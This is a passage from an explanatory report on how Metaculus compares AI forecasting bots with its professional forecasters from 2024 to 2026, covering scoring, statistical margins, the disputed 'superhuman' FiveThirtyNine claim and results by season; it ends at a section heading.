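# Professional forecasters against AI bots in the Metaculus tournaments, 2024 to 2026

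## How Metaculus compares bots with professional forecasters

Since July 2024, the forecasting site Metaculus has compared AI programs with a team of ten professional forecasters six times, using the same questions about future events, and the professionals have finished ahead each time. Their lead was statistically significant in three of the first four comparisons, but in the two from 2026 it was too small to distinguish from zero. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, reports the latest lead as 0.26 points per question.

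The physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin started Metaculus as a place to ask questions with checkable answers. A typical question is whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing before 15 March 2026. Users answer with probabilities, rather than buying and selling shares in an outcome as they would on a prediction market. Metaculus combines these probabilities into a published Community Prediction, which is a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. Once the outcome is clear, Metaculus "resolves" the question and scores everyone who answered.

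For some projects Metaculus hires a small group of its users, called Pro Forecasters, or Pros. It picks them for their accuracy over several years and for explaining their reasoning clearly. In July 2026 a critic said the selection came down to who had the best streak in the previous quarter. Metaculus replied that every Pro had forecast on at least 176 resolved questions, that the median Pro had forecast on over 900, and that by its own estimate all of them ranked in the top 0.1% of forecasters on the site. One Pro, Peter Wildeford, co-founded a think tank on AI policy. Pros have also forecast respiratory disease for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which Metaculus advertises to prospective clients. The Pros are therefore a demanding human benchmark, and a bot could lose to them and still beat nearly everyone else on the site.

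In these tournaments, a bot is a program that uses a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) to research a question and submit a probability without human help. Hobbyists, students and companies enter bots to compete for prize money. Metaculus also runs its own simple bots, the Metac Bots, which share one standard prompt and differ mainly in which language model they use.

### Why the questions concern the future

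Researchers who want quick results test language models on past questions and try to hide the answers, a method called backtesting. The answers can still leak, because the model's training data may include the outcome or its search tool may return an article published after the supposed forecast date. In September 2024, Metaculus gave this leakage as a main reason for using live questions, which open before anyone knows the answers. Each season also has new questions, so developers can't tune a bot to a fixed test.

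On live questions, a bot could do extremely well without any reasoning by copying the Community Prediction or the price on a prediction market. Metaculus therefore favoured questions that did not appear on other sites, and it closed them to bots before revealing any community forecast. A live season also takes months and yields about a hundred comparisons with the Pros, whereas a backtest can cover thousands of questions in an afternoon.

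### One season, step by step

Wilson's *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (2026) reports on the spring 2026 season, which ran from 7 January to 15 April and used the current procedure. Metaculus opened a new question to the bots every two hours, day and night, and closed it an hour and a half later. It asked 327 questions this way and later annulled 30. A total of 173 bots competed.

Metaculus drew 100 of those questions, more or less at random, and also put them to ten Pros, who had three days for each. The Pros worked in a private area of the site that the bots could not read. The bots had the last hour and a half of the Pros' three days, so both sides finished at the same time. One question was too ambiguous to resolve, which left 99 for the comparison.

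Metaculus then ranks all the bots on the questions that the Pros did not receive, and the top ten become the bot team. With 173 entrants, some will do well on any given set of questions by luck. If Metaculus chose the team using the same questions on which it compares the bots with the Pros, that luck would inflate the team's score.

Metaculus combines each team's ten forecasts into one. For yes/no questions it takes the median, which with ten forecasters is the midpoint between the fifth and sixth highest forecasts. For multiple-choice questions it takes the median for each option and rescales the results to add up to 100%. For numeric questions, where a forecast is a curve of probabilities over possible values, it averages the curves. If a bot misses a question, Metaculus calculates the team forecast from the other bots' forecasts.

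### From probabilities to a score

The best-known measure of forecasting accuracy is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome across all questions. The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* gives the formula as (1/N) Σ (f − o)². Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50% gives a score of 0.25.

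A forecaster is well calibrated if events she calls 30% likely happen about 30% of the time, and likewise for her other percentages. Calibration is valuable, but a forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing much. In spring 2026, 33% of the yes/no questions in the bot tournament resolved Yes, so a bot that answered 33% to every question would have been almost perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts would have been useless.

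Metaculus bases its own scores on the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened. Using the probability itself would reward exaggeration. In the *Scores FAQ*'s example of a fair die, someone who knows that a six has a 17% chance would score higher, on average, by saying 5%. With logarithmic scores, as with the Brier score, forecasters get the best expected result by reporting the probability they believe. Logarithmic scores also penalize confident mistakes heavily. Moving from 99% to 99.9% raises a forecaster's score by 0.009 if she is right and lowers it by 2.3 if she is wrong.

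A forecaster's peer score on a question is the average difference between their log score and everyone else's, times 100, so the peer scores on any question add up to zero. A spot peer score uses only the forecasts standing at a single moment, which in these tournaments is when the question closes. The ranking that decides the bot team adds up each bot's spot peer scores.

With only two participants, the spot peer score becomes the head-to-head score, the number behind every result in the Pro comparison. For a yes/no question that resolves Yes it is

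100 × ln(bot team's probability / Pro team's probability)

and below zero means that the Pros did better. One question in late 2024 asked whether the lowest temperature in Miami that December would stay at or above the highest temperature in Anchorage, Alaska. The bot team (that season a single bot, named pgodzinai) said 12%. The Pros' median was 86%. Miami stayed warmer, and the score was 100 × ln(0.12/0.86) = −196.9.

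When a question resolves No, the score uses the probability each side gave to No, which is one minus its forecast. If Miami had had a cold enough night, the score would have been 100 × ln(0.88/0.14) = +183.8 in the bot's favour. Multiple-choice questions use the probability each side gave to the option that came true, and numeric questions use the height of each side's forecast curve at the true value.

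An average score of −20 means that, on yes/no questions, a bot team gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability on average than the Pros did, for example roughly 49% where the Pros said 60%. This is because an average of logarithms corresponds to a geometric mean of ratios, and e^(−0.20) is about 0.82. The gap was about this size in spring 2025. In spring 2026 the average was −1.25, which means about 1% less probability, for example 59% where the Pros said 60%.

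Another guide is Metaculus's comparison with forecasts of fair coin flips. One forecaster correctly says 50% each time, and another says either 30% or 70% at random. Against the first, the second gains 33.6 points half the time and loses 51.1 the other half, an average loss of about 8.7 points per flip (Metaculus printed 8.9). The bots' average in the last quarter of 2024 was close to that loss.

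### Why a hundred questions leave wide margins

Scores on individual questions vary widely. In a set of a hundred questions, the Miami result alone moves the average by two points, more than the gap between the professionals and the bots in either season of 2026.

Metaculus therefore reports a 95% confidence interval with each average. If Metaculus repeated the same tournament many times with new questions, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true average. When the whole interval is below zero, Metaculus counts the result as a clear win for the Pros. When the interval includes zero, the season's results don't show which group is better, but they don't show that the two are equal either.

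The width of the interval around the average score is proportional to the standard deviation of the individual scores divided by the square root of the number of questions, so halving the width takes four times as many questions. In spring 2025 the average was −20.03 over 93 questions, with an interval from −28.63 to −11.41, which implies a standard deviation of about 42 points. A year later the two teams' forecasts were much closer together, the standard deviation was about 18, and the interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37. At that spread, if the true gap were 1.25 points, it would take about 800 questions, or about eight seasons' worth, before the interval could be expected to exclude zero.

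Related questions provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones because their answers are correlated. For example, Metaculus once asked which of 15 countries would confirm infections with a strain of mpox. In 2024 Metaculus adjusted for this by giving each question in a group of N logically related ones a weight of log₂(N+1)/(N+1), so three related questions together counted as one and a half. By 2025 every question put to the Pros had a weight of 1, and only some bot-only questions had a lower weight.

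Individual rankings were noisier than even the organisers expected. Partway through the first tournament, a Metac Bot running Anthropic's Claude ranked 40th among the bots but first in the comparison with the Pros. Part of the reason was a question on whether "Rockstar" would win a music award. The bot gave it a 1% chance and lost 383 points when it won, but the Pros had not forecast on that question, so the loss counted only in the ranking among bots. With enough bots, one will always look superhuman in some comparison. Metaculus likened this to flipping a hundred fair coins five times each, where about three will come up heads all five times. It therefore chose a single test in advance, one bot team against one Pro team, and treats individual rankings as background.

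### Choices that could favour one side

The Pros have some advantages over the bots. They get days to forecast, while the bots get an hour or two. They can also read one another's forecasts and argue in the comments, whereas the bot "team" is only a calculation that Metaculus makes afterwards. The Pros have also had practice working in the same ten-person format. In its report on spring 2025, Metaculus suggested that the Pros might have improved, and the Pros it asked attributed this mostly to learning to work together. Because the bots are scored relative to the Pros, their score falls when the Pros improve, even if the bots forecast as well as before.

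It is less clear how much the time limit hurts the bots. A program can run its searches and make several forecasts within minutes, so an hour and a half is probably enough for most of them. Money may limit them more than time. Price kept most entrants in spring 2025 from using o3, the OpenAI model that did best in Metaculus's own comparison. The Pros may use AI tools in their research, so the contest is not strictly between humans and AI.

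Other choices help the bots. Metaculus picks the bot team from a large field based on results from that same season, while the Pros qualify on past records. The bots forecast in the final hour and a half, with access to the latest news, while a Pro who answered on the first day has to come back and update. On numeric questions, Metaculus rejects forecasts that put almost no probability inside the permitted range. This spares bots the penalty for their worst errors, though humans cannot enter such forecasts either. Some bot makers also found that they could raise their scores by concentrating probability on whole numbers, which is impractical for a person drawing a curve on a screen. Metaculus converted the affected questions to a format that removes this advantage.

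Metaculus scores the comparison and also sells the Pros' services, so it has some interest in their winning. But it published its method before the first results were in, and it has released forecasts and analysis code that outsiders can check. It is hard to tell whether all this gives either side a net advantage, and no season has tested the two teams under identical time limits.

### What changed between seasons

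The first tournament, according to Metaculus' *Q3 AI Forecasting Benchmark Tournament* (2024), was to be one of four quarterly rounds with $30,000 in prizes each. The main contest now repeats every four months for $50,000, as part of a wider benchmark that Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) describes. The rules moved as well:

| | July–October 2024 | April–June 2025 | January–April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
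| Question types | Yes/no | Yes/no, numeric, multiple choice | Yes/no, numeric, multiple choice |
| Time for bots | 24 hours | 2 hours | 1.5 hours |
| Time for Pros | 1 to 3 days | 2 days | 3 days |
| Bot team | Up to ten, size varies | Top ten | Top ten |

All the questions in 2024 had yes/no answers. Metaculus split a numeric question such as "What will US GDP be?" into several yes/no questions with different thresholds, partly so that bot makers wouldn't have to use its complicated system for submitting probability curves. It added numeric and multiple-choice questions in the first quarter of 2025. The bots had particular trouble with multiple choice, and Metaculus said the new formats might partly explain why their scores were lower in 2025 than in 2024.

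Metaculus simplified its rule for choosing the bot team at the same time. Under the 2024 rule, it first picked the ten bots whose scores on the bot-only questions were most reliably above average. It then tested teams of different sizes on those questions and kept the one whose median forecast was most accurate. In the last quarter of 2024 that produced a team of one bot, pgodzinai, which was compared with ten Pros on a question about the weather in Miami. Since the start of 2025, the team has consisted of the ten bots with the highest total scores on the bot-only questions.

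## The claim that FiveThirtyNine was superhuman, September 2024

On 8 September 2024, while the first Metaculus tournament was still running, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a US non-profit, announced a forecasting bot that it called superhuman. The political forecaster Nate Silver had recently said on a podcast that AI might need "15 or 20" years to reach that level. Phan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Superhuman Automated Forecasting*, presented their bot as a reply to him. They named it FiveThirtyNine after FiveThirtyEight, the site Silver founded. They wrote that it beat experienced forecasters and roughly matched crowds of them.

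Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS and one of the bot's makers, added on Twitter that AI forecasters would "soon automate most prediction markets". The thread had over half a million views within two days. The Decoder's *CAIS claims their AI forecaster "FiveThirtyNine" beats human experts* called the losing side an "expert crowd", although it consisted of ordinary Metaculus users rather than Pros.

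### How the bot worked and how CAIS tested it

FiveThirtyNine was OpenAI's model GPT-4o with a search tool and a prompt to act as an AI that is superhuman at forecasting. It had no extra training. It took seconds to answer a question, such as whether Donald Trump would win the 2024 election. The model first wrote search queries for news and opinion articles and summarized the key facts in the results. It then listed reasons for and against, weighed them by strength, corrected for the negativity and sensationalism of news coverage, and wrote down a tentative probability. After checking that number for plausibility, it gave a final one, which was 52% for Trump.

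CAIS backtested FiveThirtyNine on 177 Metaculus questions with known answers. GPT-4o's training data was supposed to stop in October 2023, and CAIS limited the search to articles published before a set date, so in principle the bot had no more information than the human forecasters had. CAIS sampled five forecasts per question and averaged the scores.

The announcement reported accuracy of 87.7% ± 1.4 for the bot and 87.0% for the crowd. Accuracy normally means the share of questions on which a forecaster was on the right side of 50%, so a forecast of 51% counts the same as one of 99%. On 177 questions, the bot's figure corresponds to about 155 correct answers and the crowd's to 154.

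The four-page technical report, *LLMs Are Superhuman Forecasters*, also gave Brier scores, where lower is better. The bot's raw forecasts scored 0.0999, worse than the crowd's 0.0952. After a correction called Platt scaling, they scored 0.0934, better than the crowd.

Platt scaling adjusts a forecaster's probabilities with a formula fitted to questions whose answers are known. It turns each forecast p into a new forecast q by

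ln(q / (1 − q)) = a · ln(p / (1 − p)) + b

where a and b are the same for every question. If a is above 1, forecasts move away from 50%, which helps a forecaster who is too timid. With a = 1.5 and b = 0, for example, 70% becomes 78% and 90% becomes 96%. If a is below 1, forecasts move towards 50%.

### What CAIS meant by "superhuman"

CAIS argued that crowds of forecasters are "for the most part superhuman", because their combined forecast beats nearly every individual's, and that a bot as good as a crowd is therefore superhuman too. It compared this to calling image classifiers superhuman at ImageNet, a standard set of test pictures, even though doctored pictures can fool them.

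That is a legitimate but weak use of the word, since a bot can be better than most people and still be well behind the best. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, later found this pattern on 464 Metaculus questions. The best models nominally beat the crowd's Brier score but did significantly worse than a group of experts.

Four days after the announcement, the forecasting company FutureSearch used a stricter definition in *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting*. A superhuman bot must consistently beat the crowd on a large number of randomly selected questions, and one that only ties with the crowd is "human-level". One reader thought this was unfair to the bots because so few humans could pass. Another pointed out that the crowd forecast gives extra weight to recent forecasts, so some of its advantage over individuals comes simply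 from fresher news.

CAIS worded the claim differently in different places. On its own site, it described "a superhuman AI forecasting bot" and concluded that since crowds are superhuman, "so is FiveThirtyNine". In the version on the discussion forum LessWrong, titled *AI forecasting bots incoming*, it wrote only "an AI forecasting bot", called the bot superhuman "in a similar sense", and referred readers to a list of limitations. An early version of its account of the test introduced a question about Israel attacking Iran with the word "Concretely", and a reader asked whether all 177 questions were about that. CAIS changed the word to "For example". In both versions, it claimed that the bot was about as good as the crowd.

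### Could the bot have seen the answers?

Most of the early criticism was about leakage. One commenter on *AI forecasting bots incoming* tried CAIS's example, searching Google for "Israel attack on Iran" with results limited to before October 2023. The first article was dated August 2022 but included updates from 19 April 2024. The bot's code looked for a publication date in the page's hidden tags, which also gave 2022.

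One of the technical report's co-authors replied in the comments on Manifold, a prediction market site, that CAIS had filtered articles more carefully than its critics assumed. The commenter rechecked the code and agreed that it also looked for the date an article was last updated, but doubted that websites fill in that tag reliably.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) also points out that CAIS's filtering, even when it works, can make the bot's task easier than the humans' was. Suppose an article first reported that a deal was likely, and its publisher later updated it to report that the deal had collapsed. A working filter will remove the article, but a forecaster at the time would have read the original and might have been misled by it.

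Search results can leak later information even when nobody has edited the articles, because today's search engine ranks the old pages. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018, the Wuhan Institute of Virology featured prominently, though few people outside the field had reason to look for it before the pandemic.

The model's training data may have contained some answers. Danny Halawi, an AI researcher who had built his own forecasting system, found that GPT-4o could identify Mike Johnson as Speaker of the US House of Representatives. Johnson became Speaker in late October 2023, and Metaculus had a question on it. When Paleka and colleagues told GPT-4o that its training data ran to November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November, for a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping. They conceded that this could have been a guess, since newspapers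 in October had discussed a possible November meeting. If the training data ran only a few weeks past the official cutoff, it could reveal answers only to questions settled in those weeks, so search probably leaked more answers.

None of this shows how much leakage helped FiveThirtyNine. Paleka and colleagues wrote that they had no proof that the flaws they found had inflated anyone's results. But CAIS claimed a lead of about one question in 177, which a little leakage would be enough to produce.

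### Rescaling and the size of the lead

The bot beat the crowd on Brier score only after Platt scaling, which CAIS did not apply to the crowd's forecasts. FutureSearch asked whether the bot would still have won if the crowd's forecasts had been scaled too. This is a good objection to the claim that the bot understood events better than the crowd did, but a weaker one to the bot as a product, because its makers can include any correction that works. When Metaculus later tried Platt scaling on bots from its own tournaments, their Brier scores on yes/no questions improved by 0.016 on average.

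The lead was also tiny. A difference of 0.0018 in average Brier score over 177 questions adds up to about 0.32. A single question could account for all of it, such as one where the crowd gave a 60% chance, the bot gave 20% and the event did not happen. CAIS published no significance test. The "± 1.4" on the accuracy figure probably describes variation between the bot's five forecasts, since the standard error from having only 177 questions would be larger, at about 2.5 points.

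One or two questions could also have produced the bot's deficit before rescaling. Taken at face value, the backtest shows that the bot was about as accurate as the crowd, which matches the more careful claims in the announcement.

### Halawi's rerun

Halawi's other, more damaging finding came from running CAIS's code, with the same models, prompts and search, on 324 new questions that had all opened after November 2023. The bot's Brier score was 0.195 and the crowd's was 0.141. The bot's score was about halfway between the crowd's and the 0.25 it would have got by always answering 50%.

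Brier scores from different sets of questions are not comparable because some sets are easier, so it means little that 0.195 is about twice 0.0999. The bot's score can be compared with the crowd's on the same questions, and in Halawi's test the bot trailed the crowd by 30 times the lead that CAIS had reported. Since Halawi used CAIS's search code, any leaks through search should have helped the bot in his test as well. His questions opened later, so their answers were less likely to be in the training data.

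The choice of questions may explain some of the difference. The technical report gave almost no detail on how CAIS had picked its 177 questions, and readers learned only from the Manifold comments that each question had to have at least 20 forecasters. Halawi published his result as a Twitter thread rather than a paper, and one LessWrong commenter wanted someone else to repeat it before trusting it.

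Other evidence from the time fits his result better than it fits CAIS's. Halawi had led the work on *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024), which described a much more elaborate system with its own article search. That system trailed the crowd by 0.179 to 0.149. It would be surprising if a single prompt with a basic search had closed that gap a few months later. In the first ranking from *ForecastBench* (2024), a benchmark of questions about the future, the median forecast of a group from the general public beat every model. Only superforecasters, people with a proven record of unusually accurate forecasts, did better.

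### Mistakes in the public demo

CAIS put the bot online for anyone to try, and users soon found strange answers. It gave Iran a 35% chance of having a nuclear weapon before 2030 but only 30% before 2040. These can't both be right, since anything that happens before 2030 also happens before 2040. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 9/16/24* (2024), asked about Próspera, a small charter city in Honduras. The bot gave the city a 35% chance of having at least 1,000 people in 2027 and the same chance of having 100,000 in 2028. It gave Joe Biden a 55% chance of still being president in October 2025, although he had dropped out of the election months earlier.

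These users were looking for mistakes, and a forecaster can be accurate on average while giving silly answers to odd questions. Phan and colleagues had also warned that the bot's probabilities were not always consistent and that it did poorly on recent events and on questions about to resolve.

A user's comparison on 16 September is harder to dismiss, because it used ordinary questions that were open on Metaculus and Manifold. The bot gave a 60% chance that Russia would completely ban YouTube by the end of the month, while Metaculus gave 2%. It gave Jimmy Carter a 35% chance of reaching his hundredth birthday on 1 October, even when told that he was still alive. Manifold gave 95%, and Carter did turn 100. The same user put the bot's prompt into ChatGPT without any news articles and asked whether China would invade Taiwan by 2030. ChatGPT gave 20% and the full bot gave 18%, so the search may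 not have added much.

Hendrycks defended the word "superhuman" in the Manifold comments. Metaculus staff invited him to enter a single-prompt bot in their tournament and offered to pay for its use of the model. There is no sign that FiveThirtyNine entered. In *AI and Its Consequences*, a set of predictions, Khoja, one of the bot's makers, treats it as an open question whether AIs will "meaningfully outperform most trained humans" at geopolitical forecasting by the end of November 2026, although the 2024 announcement had already claimed that the bot was better than experienced forecasters.

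### Three similar claims

FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasting, reviewed FiveThirtyNine together with three other papers from 2024. It disclosed that a simple prompt with superhuman accuracy would make much of its work obsolete. The first version of the review wrongly accused CAIS of comparing the bot with five randomly chosen users instead of the real crowd, and FutureSearch withdrew the accusation when a reader questioned it.

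Its criticism of Schoenegger and colleagues' *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* is easy to check. They found the median forecast of 12 language models on 31 questions equivalent to a human crowd's, but they counted two forecasters as equivalent if their Brier scores were within 0.081 of each other. The human crowd scored 0.19, so by that standard it was also equivalent to someone who answers 50% to every question and scores 0.25.

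Hsieh and colleagues, in *Reasoning and Tools for Human-Level Forecasting*, used Manifold questions that resolved within two weeks, many of which probably had few traders. They also ran their models after the human forecasts used for comparison were made, and relied on Google's date filter to hide what had happened in between. FutureSearch thought Halawi's paper was by far the best of the four and objected mainly to its framing. Its title describes the system as "approaching" human level, but the system's Brier score was 0.03 worse than the human one, and the paper treats a difference of 0.02 as large.

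FutureSearch concluded that the best bots could already beat average and even experienced forecasters, but that any bot was very unlikely to be close to the crowd or to the top 2% of Metaculus users. So it agreed with CAIS about experienced individuals, and their dispute was over the crowd.

### Why backtests are hard to trust

Paleka and colleagues found problems that better search filters would not fix. One is that the choice of questions can reveal the answers. For example, a backtest run in 2025 might include a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the question had already resolved by 2025, the answer must be no. At least 3.8% of the questions in Halawi's dataset had resolved early in this way, and at least 10% of those in another dataset were trivial for the same reason. Paleka and colleagues did not publish a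 figure for CAIS's questions.

Another problem is that a model may copy existing forecasts. Metaculus guards against this in its live tournaments, but it is harder to prevent in a backtest. Questions from forecasting sites often come with years of public forecasts, which the model may have seen in training or may find through search.

### A stronger claim from 2025

The best-supported claim of this kind came a year later from a lab at the hedge fund Bridgewater. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which several AI agents search the news repeatedly and make separate forecasts. A supervising agent then reconciles the forecasts, and Platt scaling adjusts the result. In a backtest on two rounds of *ForecastBench* questions, the system had a Brier score of 0.108, compared with 0.111 for the superforecasters' median forecast.

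Superforecasters are a much harder test than the Metaculus crowd. Alur and colleagues also measured leakage, which CAIS had not done, and estimated that 1.65% of their search results contained information from after the forecast date. If leaks were spread evenly, a forecast based on 20 results would have a 28% chance of including at least one. Leaks probably cluster on a few questions, and many would not reveal the answer. Still, the lead over the superforecasters was only 0.003, and a few leaked answers could account for it.

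Superforecasters still led the benchmark's own leaderboard in October 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score, adjusted for question difficulty, of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best language model. These scores are not directly comparable with Bridgewater's.

Alur and colleagues also ran a live test, where leakage was impossible. From 15 to 26 August 2025, their system forecast the outcomes of 64 prediction markets and had a Brier score of 0.1002. Without search, its score was 3.6 times as high. This time they compared the system with market prices rather than superforecasters, and they acknowledged that 64 markets were too few to tell whether the system or the market was more accurate.

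## The first four tournaments, July 2024 to June 2025

Metaculus published its first comparison on 10 October 2024, a month after CAIS called FiveThirtyNine superhuman. The Pros beat the bots, and did so again in the next three quarterly tournaments.

| Tournament | Bots entered | Size of bot team | Shared questions | Head-to-head score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 (July–September) | 55 | 9 | 113 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
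| Q4 2024 (October–December) | 44 | 1 | 96 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| Q1 2025 (January–March) | 45 | 10 | 96 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 (April–June) | 96 | 10 | 93 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |

The question counts for 2024 are weighted, so the 122 questions that the two sides shared in Q4 count as 96.

The Pros outperformed the bots individually as well as when their forecasts were combined. In both 2025 tournaments, Metaculus also ranked individual Pros and bots together on the shared questions, and the ten Pros took the first ten places. The best bots, which ran OpenAI's o1 in Q1 and o3 in Q2, came 11th. However, the Pros could read one another's forecasts, so their individual results were not independent.

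### Why the bots lost in 2024

The Q3 bots overestimated how likely events were. Liptay (2024) reported in *Can AI Outpredict Humans?* that events the bot team forecast at 29% happened only 12% of the time. On the five questions where the bots did worst against the Pros, the bots' forecasts were 70% to 75%, the Pros' were much lower, and all five resolved No. A developer can easily reduce this bias with a formula that lowers the forecasts, for instance from 30% to 20%.

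The bots were also worse at distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not. Metaculus measures this ability, called discrimination, by subtracting a forecaster's average probability on questions that resolved No from their average on questions that resolved Yes. A perfect forecaster scores 100 percentage points, and someone who gives every question the same probability scores 0. The Pros scored 36 and the bots 21.

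Discrimination also falls when a forecaster is cautious. If the Pros had moved all their forecasts halfway towards 50%, their discrimination would have fallen from 36 points to 18, even though they would have known just as much. The Q3 bots stayed closer to 50% than the Pros, so caution may explain part of the difference.

The bots' third weakness was simple arithmetic. Metaculus asked whether the total value of all cryptocurrencies would be above $1.5 trillion on 29 September 2024, whether it would be above $2 trillion, and whether it would be between the two. The probabilities for the second and third questions should add up to the probability for the first. Across questions of this kind, the sum was 1.02 times what it should have been for the Pros and 1.24 times for the bot team. At the bot team's ratio, a forecaster who gave the first question 50% would give the other two a total of 62%.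 Liptay calls this a lack of scope sensitivity, meaning that the forecasts don't respond properly to the size of the quantity in the question. Most individual bots did considerably worse than the team.

The only bot on the Q4 team, pgodzinai, partly avoided this problem. Its maker, software engineer Phil Godzin, had a language model group related questions and forecast them together. He then ran GPT-4o three times and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet five times, dropped the two most extreme answers and averaged the other six. He also mentioned in the prompt that about 35% of Metaculus questions resolve Yes. The bot's forecasts were well calibrated, as were the Pros'.

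The bot still lost, because its discrimination was 26 points against the Pros' 44. On questions that resolved Yes, its average forecast was only 50%. Timidity is a poor explanation this time, since a timid forecaster would have been badly calibrated. If a forecaster is perfectly calibrated, discrimination equals

Var(f) / (p(1 − p))

where Var(f) is the variance of the forecasts and p is the share of questions that resolve Yes. This is the share of the variation in outcomes that the forecasts explain. By this measure the Pros' forecasts explained about 44% of the variation and the bot's about 26%. Metaculus thought the bot's written reasoning usually covered the right considerations, and that the Pros were better at finding information.

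### A wrong forecast that won

One Q4 question asked whether Nvidia would have the largest market value of any company at the end of 2024. The Pros knew that Nvidia was worth about $3.6 trillion and forecast 72%. In its comments, the bot put the value at $1.2 trillion, about a third of the correct figure, and on that basis it forecast 3%. Nvidia did not finish first, and the bot gained 124.3 points.

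If Nvidia had finished first, the bot would have lost 317.8 points on the question, a result 442 points below its actual score. At full weight, that difference would have lowered the bot's Q4 average by 4.6 points, from −8.9 to −13.5, which is worse than its Q3 score. If the Pros' 72% was the right probability, the bot's 3% forecast had an expected loss of 194 points.

The five questions on which pgodzinai did worst are also weak evidence that the bot's probabilities were wrong. It had given the five events probabilities between 12% and 23%, and all of them happened. Metaculus pointed out that this should occur less than once in a thousand times if the bot's probabilities were right, but Metaculus chose those questions because they had gone worst. A well-calibrated forecaster who gives 20% to each of fifty events should expect about ten of them to happen, and those ten viewed alone would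 look like a very unlikely run.

### "Bots Are Closing The Gap"

Molly and Liptay (2025) announced the Q4 result in February in *Metaculus Q4 AI Benchmarking*. They subtitled the post "Bots Are Closing The Gap", but reported that neither the Pros' lead that quarter nor the change since Q3 was statistically significant.

Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum objected. One first skimmed the post and thought that bots were almost as good as Pros, then read it more slowly and concluded that both main results were null. He pointed out that a tournament with a single question could also have produced no significant difference. Another wanted the summary to give the size of the effect rather than its significance. A Metaculus author agreed that the title was "a bit dramatic", but still found −8.9 impressive. In the same reply, the author described both the Q3 and Q4 results as null, which was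 wrong about Q3, when the Pros' lead was significant.

The readers were right about the trend. The score had improved by 2.4 points, a change with a standard error of about 7 points, as implied by the published intervals. *Forecasting AI Forecasting*, an outside analysis, also described the Q4 score as an improvement, then added an update when the Q1 score came out at −17.7.

By June the subtitle had become "Human Pros Crush Bots" (Wilson and Bash, 2025, *Q1 AI Benchmarking Results*), although the Q4 and Q1 intervals overlapped from −18.8 to −7.0. The October post on Q2 was subtitled "Pros Maintain Clear Lead" and reported no clear trend in either direction (Wilson and Bash, 2025, *Q2 AI Benchmark Results*).

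### Why the scores fell in 2025

The bots did badly on some of the numeric and multiple-choice questions that Metaculus added in 2025. These are their head-to-head scores by type, with the number of questions in brackets:

| | Yes/no | Numeric | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | −9.8 (48) | −8.7 (20) | −37.5 (24) |
| Q2 2025 | −14.8 (55) | −23.2 (21) | −32.9 (17) |

In Q1, multiple choice made up a quarter of the questions but more than half of the bots' total deficit. On yes/no questions alone, the bots' scores in the four tournaments were −11.3, −8.9, −9.8 and −14.8, which shows no clear trend. The new formats therefore account for most of the drop in Q1 but less of the drop in Q2, when the yes/no score also fell. With about fifty yes/no questions per season, the standard error is about 6 points, so the fall from −9.8 to −14.8 could easily be noise. The yes/no questions had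 also changed, since Metaculus created many of the 2024 ones by splitting up numeric or multiple-choice questions.

Some of the trouble with the new formats came from faulty software rather than poor judgement. In Q2, many bots shared code that misread multiple-choice answers, and Metaculus had to relaunch eight questions. One bot maker reported that about 30% of his individual runs failed on numeric and multiple-choice questions. Another said his biggest loss came from getting the units wrong on a question in millions. The prompt for Metaculus's own Metac Bots left out the upper and lower limits of the numeric questions.

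Practicing as a team may also have helped the Pros, but the evidence is mostly their own impression. A better test would be to compare them each season with a bot that never changed.

Chance alone could explain the overall trend. The best and worst scores, −8.9 and −20.03, are only about 1.7 standard errors apart. Metaculus noted that the true gap might have been around 15 points all along. If it was, four results would be at least this spread out roughly three times in ten. The average of the four scores, with more weight on the more precise ones, is −14.9, with an interval from about −20 to −10. The tournaments therefore give strong evidence that the Pros were ahead but very little evidence about whether the bots were catching up.

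### The GPT-4o bot as a control

Metaculus also looked for progress among the bots by tracking the rank of the same simple GPT-4o bot, which it had entered in every tournament. If that bot fell in the ranking, the others had presumably improved. The GPT-4o bot finished 4th of 55, then 17th of 44, 44th of 45 and 82nd of 96.

This is reasonable evidence that the field got better, but the control was not very steady. The bot's news source changed from Perplexity to AskNews after the first tournament, its prompt changed slightly in Q1 2025, and OpenAI updated the model. Ranks also depend on who enters. A newcomer starts at zero points, in the middle of the table, ahead of any bot with a negative score. Metaculus entered 3 bots in the first tournament and 42 in the fourth, and several of the 42 ran newer models. Relative to the size of the field, GPT-4o ranked slightly higher in Q2 than in Q1.

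The bot may also have become worse in absolute terms. Metaculus' *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) warns that a bot's accuracy gradually declines as its model's training data goes out of date, even if it can search the news. GPT-4o's training data ended in 2023, so by Q2 2025 it was missing more than a year and a half of events.

A second control, the Claude 3.5 Sonnet bot, showed a different pattern. It came 13th of 55, 42nd of 44, 34th of 45 and 54th of 96. Its fall to near the bottom in the second tournament and recovery to near the middle by the fourth are hard to reconcile with a field that was steadily outperforming older models by more each time.

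Metaculus concluded that there was weak evidence that bots were getting better on yes/no questions, and that it could not be sure of much else. Even a clear improvement across the field would not necessarily mean a smaller gap to the Pros, because bots in the middle of the table can improve a lot while the top ten, which face the Pros, do not.

### What separated good bots from bad ones

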